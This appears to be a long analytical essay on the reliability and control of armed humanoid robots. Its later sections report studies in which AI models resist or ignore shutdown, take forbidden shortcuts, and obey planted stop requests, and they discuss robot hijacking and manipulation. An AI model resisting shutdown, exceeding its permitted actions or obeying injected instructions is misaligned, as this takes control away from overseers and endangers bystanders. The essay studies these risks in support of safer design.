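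Most of these failures would be harmless, such as missing a door handle, and a good robot would try again. Figure reports that its kitchen robot recovered from errors during its 61 actions. But a robot cannot undo a shot it fired by mistake. Errors may also cluster, because a model that mistakes one resident's work jacket for a uniform will probably make the same mistake about a neighbour in a similar jacket.

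Testers need a great many trials to show that serious failures are rare. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so testers who see no failures in n trials can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After a hundred trials without a failure, they can rule out only rates above about 3 per cent. To show that the robot kills a civilian in fewer than 1 in 10,000 missions, an army would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take more than eight years at ten trials a day. If the robot failed once, the army would need about 47,000 trials in total.

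A hundred robots working in parallel could finish 30,000 trials in a month, if the army had enough buildings and enough people to play residents and gunmen. The result would hold only for conditions like those in the trials. An enemy who learned that the robot ignored people in medical clothing would start wearing it, and the old figures would no longer apply. Boulanin says that tests cannot cover every situation a system might meet, and that there is no formal method for evaluating the reliability of generative AI.

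A model update restarts the count, since the 30,000 trials were of the old model. This may seem pedantic when the update only improves the robot's footing on stairs. But Helix uses a single set of parameters for all its behaviours, so retraining it for one purpose could change another. Testers can repeat a sample of the old trials, and the earlier evidence probably retains some value, but the 3/n rule does not tell them how much. (The legal review of weapons whose software changes runs into the same difficulty.)

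Comparing robots with soldiers is a fair way to decide what error rate is acceptable, but it is less help in finding out what a robot's error rate is. Armies do not test soldiers 30,000 times before sending them into buildings, and it would be odd to demand perfection from a robot that replaces a frightened nineteen-year-old. But commanders have long experience of how trained people behave in unfamiliar places, and a recruit who can explain when to hold fire will usually also know when to do so at the door of a building. The benchmark results give reason to doubt that the same is true of the models.

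Boulanin expects military safety requirements to slow the use of generative AI in weapons, because armies usually want guarantees of reliability before they adopt a system. He also notes that Ukraine's forces have taken a relaxed approach to certification since the war began. An army under attack may well accept a system that has been tested in only a few hundred trials.

### Narrower jobs and fixed rules

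Engineers can reduce the problem by giving the robot narrower tasks. A humanoid that carries crates between two depots on a known route meets far fewer situations than one that clears buildings, so trials on that route are a good guide to how it will perform. Boulanin recommends limiting the types of target a weapon may engage and the duration, area and scale of its operations, and adding safeguards that stop the system from changing those limits without human control. A geofence, a boundary in software that the robot may not cross, would keep it from chasing someone into the next house, but the robot would need a way to find its position indoors, where satellite signals are weak.

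Google DeepMind recommends several layers of protection: a model that judges whether an action makes sense, conventional controllers that prevent collisions and limit force, and safety mechanisms built into the hardware. Engineers can test limits on speed or force without understanding the model. An army could also fit its rifles with locks that the robot cannot open, but these would not stop it from using weapons the enemy left behind.

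These measures help least with decisions that depend on what a scene means. A geofence can keep a robot on the second floor, but it doesn't limit what the robot does there. Zhu and colleagues give a domestic example in which a conventional safety system approves a robot arm's path because the arm will hit nothing, and the arm then lowers a phone into water. A rule against shooting people who surrender has the same weakness, because a model still has to recognise the surrender.

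Zhu and colleagues tried to close the gap with three checks. A separate model reviews the task, then each proposed action, and then irreversible operations such as opening the gripper. If it rejects an action, the planner has to propose another. The checks reduced harm for all six models with little loss in completed tasks, and four models caused no harm on the physical robot. This is the best evidence that added safeguards work, but the trial was small. If each of the 13 physical tasks ran once, a model that caused no harm could still have a true harm rate of about 20 per cent. At first, a general-purpose model took about 20 seconds per check, so the researchers switched to smaller models that only return a score or a choice.

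If the planner proposed a harmful action in 1 mission out of 100, and the AI model that checks its proposals missed 1 in 100 of those, harm would fall to 1 mission in 10,000, but only if their errors were independent. In this design, both models use the robot's camera images and the same written safety policy, so smoke or an unfamiliar uniform could mislead both at once. An army would have to test the two together over thousands of missions before relying on the 1-in-10,000 figure.

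Restrictions are most convincing for jobs such as carrying crates on a known route, which a wheeled vehicle can often do more cheaply. In an unfamiliar building, a commander wants a robot that can deal with doors and people it wasn't told about, and rules strict enough to make its behaviour predictable would prevent it from doing much of that work.

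## How human override works and where it fails

An army that cannot predict what a robot will do in an unfamiliar building will want somebody who can stop it. Human override is a person's ability to veto, redirect or stop a machine while it is acting, and some national rules require a deactivation function for this purpose. Override depends on a chain of steps. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand it and decide to intervene. The command then has to reach the robot, and the robot has to enter its safe state, the condition its designers chose for a machine that stops or loses contact. A stop button does nothing for the first three steps. (An AI might also work against a stop order, which is a different problem from an order that arrives too late.)

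### Two seconds on the landing

Override prevents a harm only if:

time to notice + time to decide + link delay + time to stop < time until the harm

Suppose the operator in the street needs 1.0 second to notice that the robot has singled out the man on the landing, and 1.5 seconds to understand the scene, see that he is unarmed and decide to stop the robot. The command takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, and the robot takes 0.7 seconds to lower its rifle, for a total of 3.5 seconds. If the robot fires 2 seconds after identifying a target, it kills the man 1.5 seconds before the rifle comes down. These figures are invented, and they are optimistic because they apply only if the operator is already looking at the right screen.

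Better equipment would not save him, because noticing and deciding would still take 2.5 seconds even if the link and the robot's stop were instant. The designers could make the robot wait 4 seconds before firing, which would leave half a second to spare, but a real gunman would then have 4 seconds to shoot first.

Override is poor protection against a robot that shoots, but the same 3.5 seconds is enough to prevent slower harms. At the 6.5 kilometres an hour reported for Phantom, a robot covers about 6 metres in that time, so an operator could easily stop one that was walking towards the wrong house.

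If the robot needs approval before each shot, a slow operator delays a shot instead of failing to prevent one. The robot identifies the man, asks for permission and holds its fire while the operator takes the same 2.5 seconds to respond and the answer takes another 0.3 seconds to arrive. If the operator is distracted or the link fails, the robot does not fire. But the operator may still approve the wrong person, or the scene may change after a correct approval. If an armed man drops his rifle just after the operator presses the button, the operator has to stop the robot, and the original 3.5-second delay applies. Making approvals expire after about a second would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

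### The Patriot shootings of 2003

American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, and the investigations show how human operators can fail as a safeguard. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on its author's more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot cannot fire unless an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Its designers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else it could hit by mistake.

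In late March 2003 a battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and shot it down. The two crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams, died (MIT Technology Review, *Preventing "Fratricide"*, 2005). Commanders apparently wanted a second look before any further launch, so batteries put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode.

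A few days later the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later traced the false track to radar interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare, but the software was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers caused them to fire. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

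A human check was in place, and this officer was awake and paying attention, but he either did not know or did not remember what the machine would do once the launchers were ready. More people would not necessarily have helped. According to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database, the military inquiry found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile. An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley considers this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

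The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US defence secretary, found that the missile defence system's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the system engaged enemy missiles only nine times, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. The electronic system for telling friend from foe also performed very poorly. The board still judged the missile defence a substantial success because no attacking missile caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces.

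The two shootings made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Yet the board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the error rate per observation was tiny. A humanoid searching blocks of flats would likewise meet far more residents than gunmen. Even if it rarely mistook a resident for a gunman, such mistakes could make up a large share of its shots.

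After the second shooting, the Air Force let Patriot fire only with its specific authorisation. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, and Hawley says the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

A general asked afterwards how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is that people find it very hard to stay alert while nothing happens, are slow to take over when something does, and lose skills when the machine does the work for them. He argues that if the crew has too little training, the system is in practice fully automatic, regardless of the rules.

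Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that the Army laboratory recommended making operator control more effective and reassessing how much expertise crews needed. The Army changed its training to include situations like those in Iraq and now encourages crews to question the system's output. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that courses had not become much longer and that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

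### Automation bias and divided attention

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine it in Tesla's driver assistance, airliners and military air defence, and warn that it can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the wings and tail, then had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each picture. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which might be wrong, and participants could change their answer. The pattern of automation bias resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident.

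Military training may help. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, against 9.0 per cent for the civilians. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8 per cent of trials and the civilians in about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

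Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing as when it was still in training. This made almost no difference to the civilians. An army could use this finding by telling operators honestly how a robot had performed in trials, though a good record might make them check it less.

The experiment is a fair model of approving shots, where a robot labels somebody as armed and a person has seconds to agree, but it is a weaker model of override. An operator would most likely miss a robot going wrong because there was no alert to prompt them to act. Kahn and colleagues could measure people following bad advice, but not this kind of failure. The participants were also looking at pictures in a survey, without the pressure of having colleagues under fire.

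People can also reject a machine's correct advice. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, and the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. In the experiment, the cadets and the civilians both rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, although some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer. An operator who distrusts a robot may overrule its correct decision to hold fire.

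Ground robots in Ukraine currently get a lot of human attention. CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine's Frontline* describes a mission in which two soldiers operated a single robot, one driving and the other navigating. Ukraine wants to reverse this ratio and have one operator oversee a fleet of ground and air robots, according to Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won't* (2026). Max Maslii, a Ukrainian air force captain, expects operators to place the machines, maintain the systems that manage them and "turn them on". Pathak envisions that swarms of thousands of Phantoms will eventually be used, according to The Independent (Uganda).

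An operator who watches several robots takes longer to notice a mistake. Suppose one operator watches five robots, looking at each screen in turn for 2 seconds. If a robot identifies the wrong man at a random moment, the operator will take an average of 3.2 seconds to look at its screen, which raises the 3.5 seconds from the landing to 6.7. The robots could sound an alert whenever they found a target, but a robot that had not recognised its own mistake could not warn the operator about it.

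Prior approval works better, because a robot that nobody is watching waits. But if four robots request approval at once and each decision takes 2.5 seconds, the last robot waits 10 seconds. An operator with soldiers shouting for covering fire would be tempted to approve all four requests without checking them properly.

### When the link fails

Communication is often the weakest part of human control over ground robots in Ukraine. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, says in Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware* that a robot either stops or enters an uncontrolled state when it loses its control channel. Buildings, trees and hills block the signal even without enemy interference. The problem is widespread, since Ukrainian forces carried out more than 9,000 ground-robot missions in March 2026 alone.

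CEPA describes a robot that carried a wounded soldier across 1.7 kilometres of hostile ground. Its Starlink satellite connection dropped about every five metres, or more than 300 times, and the trip took two and a half hours. The company commander who navigated thought 95 out of 100 such missions would fail. His own unit has a robot with 16 connection points that switches automatically to whichever works best. The unit also sends relay robots and small aircraft forward to extend the signal.

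Russia also jams the satellite link. *Russia tries to jam Musk's Starlink systems to counter Ukrainian drones*, a July 2026 Reuters report published by Arab News, describes a jammer that can disrupt Starlink over about 20 square kilometres. Ukraine had detected about ten. But a jammer that strong is easy to find, and one Ukrainian regiment helped strike two.

Suppliers can interrupt the link too. On the night of 14 October 2026, SpaceX restricted Ukraine's military Starlink accounts without warning, at the request of the White House, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). Terminals lost their signal above 160 kilometres an hour. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026) reports that units lost drones worth millions of dollars and cancelled many operations before the limit ended a week later. That limit would not affect a walking humanoid, but Ukraine's ground robots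 also rely on Starlink, and a different restriction could cut them off. After Russian forces lost access to Starlink, soldiers had to accompany many of their ground robots in the open, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s ground drones lost Starlink*.

Controlling a robot through a cable avoids jamming. In April 2025, Ukraine's defence technology incubator Brave1 tested fibre-optic control on seven models of unmanned ground vehicle. The robots withstood jamming but stalled when the cables caught on debris and plants, according to Euromaidan Press' *TWZ* (2025). A humanoid trailing a cable up a staircase and through several doorways would probably have the same trouble.

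Designers therefore have to decide what a robot does when nobody can reach it. Commonly, the control station sends a regular signal, and the robot treats the link as lost if no signal arrives within a set time. A limit of half a second would make the robot with the casualty stop every few metres, while a limit of ten seconds would let a humanoid walk 18 metres and fire several times before it reacts. The choice is easier for flying drones, because many can circle until the connection returns, whereas a ground robot would have to wait in the open.

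If a robot always stops when it loses contact with its operator, an enemy can stop it by cutting the link. An army whose robots keep stopping this way will probably ask the manufacturer for robots that carry on, and aerial drones show how much it could gain. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, largely because the drones no longer needed constant manual control and a stable link.

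A drone can navigate autonomously without choosing its own targets, and CSIS found that people still made the decisions to attack. A drone can lock on to a target up to 2 kilometres away and fly the last stretch by itself. The operator still chooses the target and may lose only the chance to call off the attack. The drones that attack without a human in the loop when jammed take more control away from the operator.

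CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had barely explored autonomous navigation for ground robots, and the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* describes the technology as still in development.

### What a stopped humanoid does

Even if a stop command arrives in time, the robot needs a safe way to stop. On a typical factory robot, an emergency stop cuts power to the motors, and brakes hold the arm still. A humanoid balances by constantly correcting its posture, so cutting the power makes it collapse. Locking its joints would not help much halfway up a staircase, where it would topple, possibly onto soldiers below.

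The alternative is a controlled stop, in which the robot kneels or sits down before the motors switch off. This takes longer, and it needs working motors and balance software. An operator who hits the button because the software is misbehaving still has to rely on part of that software to bring the robot down safely.

Engineers could build separate stops for the weapon and the legs, so that the robot stops shooting at once and sits down afterwards. On a UGV with a remotely fired gun, a simple switch can break the firing circuit. A humanoid pulls the trigger of an ordinary rifle with its finger, so the stop has to work through the hands or through a lock on the rifle. LeBlanc advertises that the robots can use weapons armies already own, but this makes the weapon stop, which is the most important one, harder to build.

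Civilian engineers are still working out what a safe stop means for such machines. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which covers robots that actively keep their balance. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, so experts could still change much of the text. Novanta, a company in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. On that schedule, the standard would appear in mid-2028. Foundation hopes to be producing its next robot in quantity before then.

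The proposal behind the draft, published by the British standards body BSI, says that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, while the standard for industrial robots does not address the risks of moving around. *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather's 2025 presentation for the standards organisation ASTM, adds that existing standards overlook contact with untrained people. Residents of a building that a robot is searching would be untrained.

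The new standard will cover only industrial workplaces. An army could borrow from it, but the German standards body DIN lists underground use, severe conditions and potentially explosive environments among the standard's exclusions. It would therefore not cover work in the tunnels under Gaza or breaching doors with explosives, two jobs Foundation has discussed for Phantom.

A stop that is safe in a warehouse may also be dangerous in a war. Each time the robot carrying the wounded soldier lost its connection, it left him on an open road where drones could hit him. A Ukrainian robot with a heavy machine gun reportedly held an infantry position alone for a month and a half, and a shutdown would have left a gap in the line. Somebody also has to recover a stopped robot before the enemy does. The unit in CEPA's account built a robot with a hook to tow back broken-down ones, a job that used to put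 soldiers at risk. Its driver needed several attempts to hook a UGV that weighed 120 kilograms plus its load, and a humanoid lying on a third-floor landing would be harder to reach.

No single safe state suits all of these cases. A supply robot could return along the route it came by, a robot carrying a casualty could keep moving towards the medics, and a robot with a rifle could hold its fire whether or not it kept moving. Holding fire is the most important of these rules, but it would endanger soldiers who were counting on the robot's covering fire.

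### Limits that need no live link

Engineers can build some forms of human control into a robot before it sets off. One is a hard requirement for approval, which holds even when the link is down. Another is a time limit, which needs only a clock. If the robot's permission to use its weapon expires after 10 minutes, a robot that loses contact is dangerous for at most 10 minutes, rather than the 6 hours Foundation hopes its next battery will last. An area limit, such as a geofence, also does not need anyone watching.

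These limits don't depend on an operator stopping the robot before it fires, which the operator failed to do on the landing. Approval requires a human decision before the shot, while time and area limits restrict when and where a wrong shot can happen. Because time and area limits don't improve the decision to fire, they work best alongside approval, or where an army has good reason to think there are no civilians.

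Approval-only rules made the Patriot system nearly useless against fast missiles, but a 2.8-second wait for permission is less of a problem for a humanoid that goes into a stairwell alone, because the army risks only the robot.

Deep tunnels pose a harder problem because the robot may lose its link to the operator at the first bend. Under a strict approval rule, it could then look for tripwires and move objects, but it could not shoot. An army that found this unacceptable might let an officer approve shooting every armed person in the tunnel before the robot went in. The robot would then decide for itself who was armed, and nobody outside could correct it.

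## When the AI exceeds its orders or resists being stopped

A stop order that arrives in time can still fail if the AI ignores it. Suppose the humanoid has searched half of the second floor when its operator tells it to stop. Its planner ranks actions by how well they serve the order to clear the floor, and a stopped robot cannot clear it. The planner therefore ranks continuing above stopping, and preventing the stop command from taking effect higher still. This requires no consciousness, fear of death or ill will. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the point with a line from co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

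Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a system may have several goals at once. A robot that also has the goal of respecting its commander's wishes loses something by ignoring a stop order, so it may well obey. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told. The objection is fair, because the coffee argument shows that a task gives a robot some reason to avoid a shutdown, but whether the robot acts on that reason depends on what else its designers built in.

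### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out one design in which the robot has good reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a human plays with a robot that is considering some action. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Both players receive the same payoff, which is the action's value to the human if the action happens and zero if it does not. The robot aims only to maximise this value but is unsure what it is, while the human knows.

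Suppose the action is firing through a closed door. It is worth +10 if a gunman is behind the door and −30 if a family is, and the robot puts the chance of a gunman at 0.8. Its choices are worth:

acting at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

waiting for a faultless human: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

switching itself off: 0

Waiting is worth 6 more than acting because the human would block the shot whenever a family was there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would turn out good or bad. The off switch is useful to such a robot because the human's decision gives it new information.

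Real operators make mistakes. If the operator errs at a rate e in both directions, blocking good shots and allowing bad ones, then waiting is worth:

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 30 = 8 − 14e

This is more than 2 only when e is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent, so even an operator who is wrong 40 per cent of the time is worth waiting for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different model of error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. They accept that a robot should not defer to everyone. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

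### Why the result weakens in combat

The game assumes that waiting carries no penalty. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier work had shown the main results to depend on this assumption. In a firefight, a correct shot may lose much of its value while the robot waits for permission. If its value falls from 10 to 5 during the delay, waiting is worth 4 − 10e, which is better than acting immediately only if the operator errs less than 20 per cent of the time. If its value falls to 2.5, the robot gains nothing by waiting, even if the operator never errs. Designers can reduce the penalty for waiting by giving the robot's own survival a low value, though this helps less when the robot is covering a squad.

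Overconfidence weakens the result further. Suppose the robot puts the chance of a gunman at 0.99 when it is really 0.8. It then values acting at 9.6 and waiting at 9.9 − 10.2e, so it will wait only for an operator who errs less than about 3 per cent of the time. The West Point cadets in the classification experiment accepted wrong advice from an AI in about 8 per cent of cases, so this robot would calculate that it should ignore operators like them, even though the real danger to the family has not changed. Too much doubt is also a problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a very uncertain robot would keep asking and be too inefficient to be useful, which in a block of flats might mean a request at every door.

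Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot gives up more by deferring to a human when it has more actions to choose from, which is a problem for a machine that buyers want for its versatility. They also acknowledge that in their game the robot can learn about the action's value only from the human. A robot with another way to find out might disable its off switch, investigate for itself and then decide whether to act.

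The human in the original game also knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues dropped this assumption and found that not deferring can then be the robot's best choice in some situations, even when the human is perfectly rational. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the assistant can see which of two operating systems the code suits, and only the user knows which system the computer runs. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if it runs one kind of code without asking, because a mistake with that kind does little damage, and asks about the other kind.

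The robot on the landing and the operator in the street may each lack information the other has. The robot can see a man's hands, while the operator may know that a ceasefire began ten minutes ago. A better video feed could show the operator what the robot sees, but Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information can sometimes lead the robot to defer less.

More fundamentally, developers do not train current models the way the game assumes. The robot in the game serves the human's interests and treats every human decision as evidence of those interests. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers and reward them for completing tasks. A vision-language-action model learns largely from recordings of movements. Such training may teach a model to obey stop orders, but it does not teach the model to obey them because they are evidence of the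 human's interests. The game is therefore more useful for advising designers than for predicting how a humanoid on sale in 2027 would behave.

### Tests of whether models stop

In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot interfered with its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

Ambiguous instructions may explain such results. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined an earlier, software-only Palisade test. The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. It often treated the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle to solve. When the team stated in the instructions that shutdown took priority, Gemini and two OpenAI models stopped resisting. The team did not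 rule out self-preservation as a motive, but thought this test could not provide convincing evidence of it.

Palisade's Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) have since published a larger study of software agents, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. They also found that clear instructions mattered, yet some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Thorstad replies that the problem lay largely with one model, Grok 4, and that the most forceful wording reduced even its rate to 2 per cent. But models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, the standing text a developer supplies before any user gives an order. An army would naturally use the system prompt for a permanent rule about stopping.

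A robot might ignore a stop order to preserve itself or because its priorities are muddled. The difference matters to engineers, who can fix muddled priorities by rewriting the instructions, but not to the man on the landing. But soldiers do not word orders as carefully as researchers word prompts. If a robot is told to hold a stairwell no matter what and then told to stop, the orders conflict, and someone must have decided in advance which one prevails. In the discussion under the DeepMind post, a critic argues that developers cannot write an instruction for every such conflict. The DeepMind researchers agree that clearer instructions are only a "sticking plaster".

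Recent models comply more reliably when they can check who is giving the order. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded software work and let seven models verify each request's digital signature. They ran 63,000 tests across three sets of tasks, and the models failed to comply in 0.8, 1.4 and 3.6 per cent of cases respectively. Four models stayed at or below 1.1 per cent on every set, while the worst, Qwen 3.8 27B, reached 11.7 per cent on one.

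Some models confirmed that a request to stop was genuine and carried on anyway, often citing unfinished work. In one case, the model Kimi K3 was told that it had used 95 per cent of its budget and must stop. It responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A robot that reacted this way when told to stop because time had run out would speed up. Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons do not establish its underlying motivation.

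The models complied much less often when they had no way to verify requests. On one set of tasks, Fable 5 obeyed every signed request but ignored 23 per cent of unsigned ones. In 77 per cent of the failures with unsigned requests, the models kept working without refusing or asking for a delay, so an operator who waited for a robot to object would miss most such failures. Biyani and colleagues also planted unauthorised stop requests in files the models read. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32. Qwen, which had ignored nearly half of the unsigned requests on the same set of tasks, stopped for none. An enemy could easily halt a robot that obeys anyone who says "stop", but making it distrust such orders may lead it to ignore its own side.

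### Going beyond the order

An AI can exceed its orders before anyone tries to stop it. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models routine computer work, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking credits from another team. The rules forbade the shortcut in most versions of the tasks. The models took it in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases.

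The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the official procedure could not work. Telling models that success was critical had no comparable effect. An order that a humanoid cannot carry out by permitted means may therefore be more dangerous than an urgent one. If rubble blocks the only staircase it is allowed to use, it might go through a neighbouring flat that its orders put off limits. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their label for the behaviour implies no particular cause, and that the behaviour does not necessarily reflect planning against human interests.

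In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Reuters report that CNA published as *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and preventing "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. An army would face the same trade-off, since a robot that gives up easily would be of little use to it.

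### How far this applies to a military robot

Most of these experiments involved software work, and none involved a weapon. They are relevant to humanoids mainly because a humanoid could also use a general-purpose planner. A robot with a fixed program cannot look for a way around a stop order unless a programmer wrote that behavior into it. A planner that can get through a locked door without being told about the lock might also find ways around other obstacles, including a geofence or a soldier who tells it to turn back.

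The hardware limits what the robot could do. A Phantom MK-1 that fell over or drained its battery could not resist for long. Soldiers could push it over, but trying would be dangerous if it was pointing a rifle at them.

Narrow permissions may help more than weak hardware. A planner that can only send movement commands cannot rewrite the stop software, extend its own time limit or unlock the rifle electronically. An army can enforce such limits more easily than an office can, because an office's software assistant needs access to many systems to be useful. The limits also have to cover physical access, because a humanoid might reach a switch on its own body.

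Thorstad disputes that existing evidence shows AI systems would resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. But he does not dispute that some future systems will probably resist in some situations, and that would be enough to cause trouble for a squad leader working with a robot in a stairwell. More reassuringly, he argues that a robot that gives weight to its operator's wishes should treat an urgent "stop" as evidence that carrying on could end very badly, even if it cannot see why.

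Over the next few years, a robot seems less likely to fight its operator deliberately than to carry on after being told to stop because it gives the unfinished task too much weight, or to leave its permitted route because the route is blocked. Either of these last two failures could kill someone. The published failure rates do not show how often they would happen, because a model writing code faces different choices from one searching a building.

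### A stop that does not need the AI's cooperation

Biyani and colleagues sent each stop request to the model and recorded its response. Although this is sensible for research, it would be a poor way to stop an armed robot. An army could instead send the stop signal to a separate controller that locks the weapon and disconnects the planner, whatever the planner is doing. If this controller checked the signature on the order, the army would not have to rely on the model to recognise a genuine one. The controller could also enforce approvals and time limits, using a clock that the planner cannot reset.

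The stop could keep a humanoid from falling by cutting off only the planner and leaving a separate balance layer, like Figure's, running long enough to lower the robot to the floor. Engineers would still have to show that this works on a staircase and that the planner cannot interfere with the balance layer that takes over from it.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues for keeping the ability to stop an AI system at every point where someone could halt it. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and they found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he retained. In cases of physical harm where a stop had been possible but was absent, people usually lacked the technical means to stop the system rather than the legal authority. He also warns that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. If four humanoids shared a planner, the army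 would need a way to stop the planner as well as each robot and its weapon. Otherwise, three robots might continue the mission after the operator had stopped the fourth.

An independent stop still depends on the link unless it runs on a timer, but engineers can test it far more thoroughly than they can test the planner. A lock on a rifle's trigger either holds or fails, and they can test it thousands of times without predicting what the robot would do in an unfamiliar building.

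## Hacking, capture and faults shared across a fleet

A separate controller that locks a humanoid's rifle accepts any order with a valid signature. An enemy who steals the signing key can therefore unlock the rifle, even though the lock is working as it did in tests. An army has to worry about an enemy taking over one robot, which could then shoot the squad around it, and about an attack or fault that affects every robot of the same type.

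### How an enemy could get in

The radio link is the obvious target for an attacker. Anyone with a strong enough transmitter can jam it, but steering the robot requires sending commands that it accepts as genuine. Encrypting the link and verifying the sender protect well against a takeover by radio, but they don't prevent jamming. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide* (2021) recommends designing uncrewed systems to carry out valid commands only from their authorised controller.

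A false software update is more dangerous than a false command because it can replace the software that checks commands, and it may go to the whole fleet. An attacker could also use the supply chain to plant a flaw before the army takes delivery. A humanoid contains chips, motor controllers and software from many firms, and its model was trained on data that other people collected, so the flaw could be in any of these. Most humanoids come from Chinese manufacturers, so an army that buys a cheap commercial body may be buying it from a rival.

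Humanoids are also easy to capture intact. Unlike a missile, which destroys itself, a humanoid with a flat battery stays where it stopped until somebody collects it. The software and secret keys it carries would be a greater loss than its rifle. If every robot in the fleet used the same key, capturing one could compromise the rest. Separate keys would prevent this, but the enemy could still study the captured robot's AI model and learn how the other robots distinguish fighters from civilians.

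General-purpose AI adds a weakness that joystick-driven UGVs lack. A robot that understands speech and reads signs takes in words from everyone around it, including the enemy. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, reports that he and his colleagues talked a range of AI-controlled robots into dangerous acts. An army could make its robots accept orders only over the protected link and treat all other speech as information. But a robot still has to act on some information, such as a shout that there are children in the room. Models also do not always distinguish orders from information, as the tests with planted stop requests showed.

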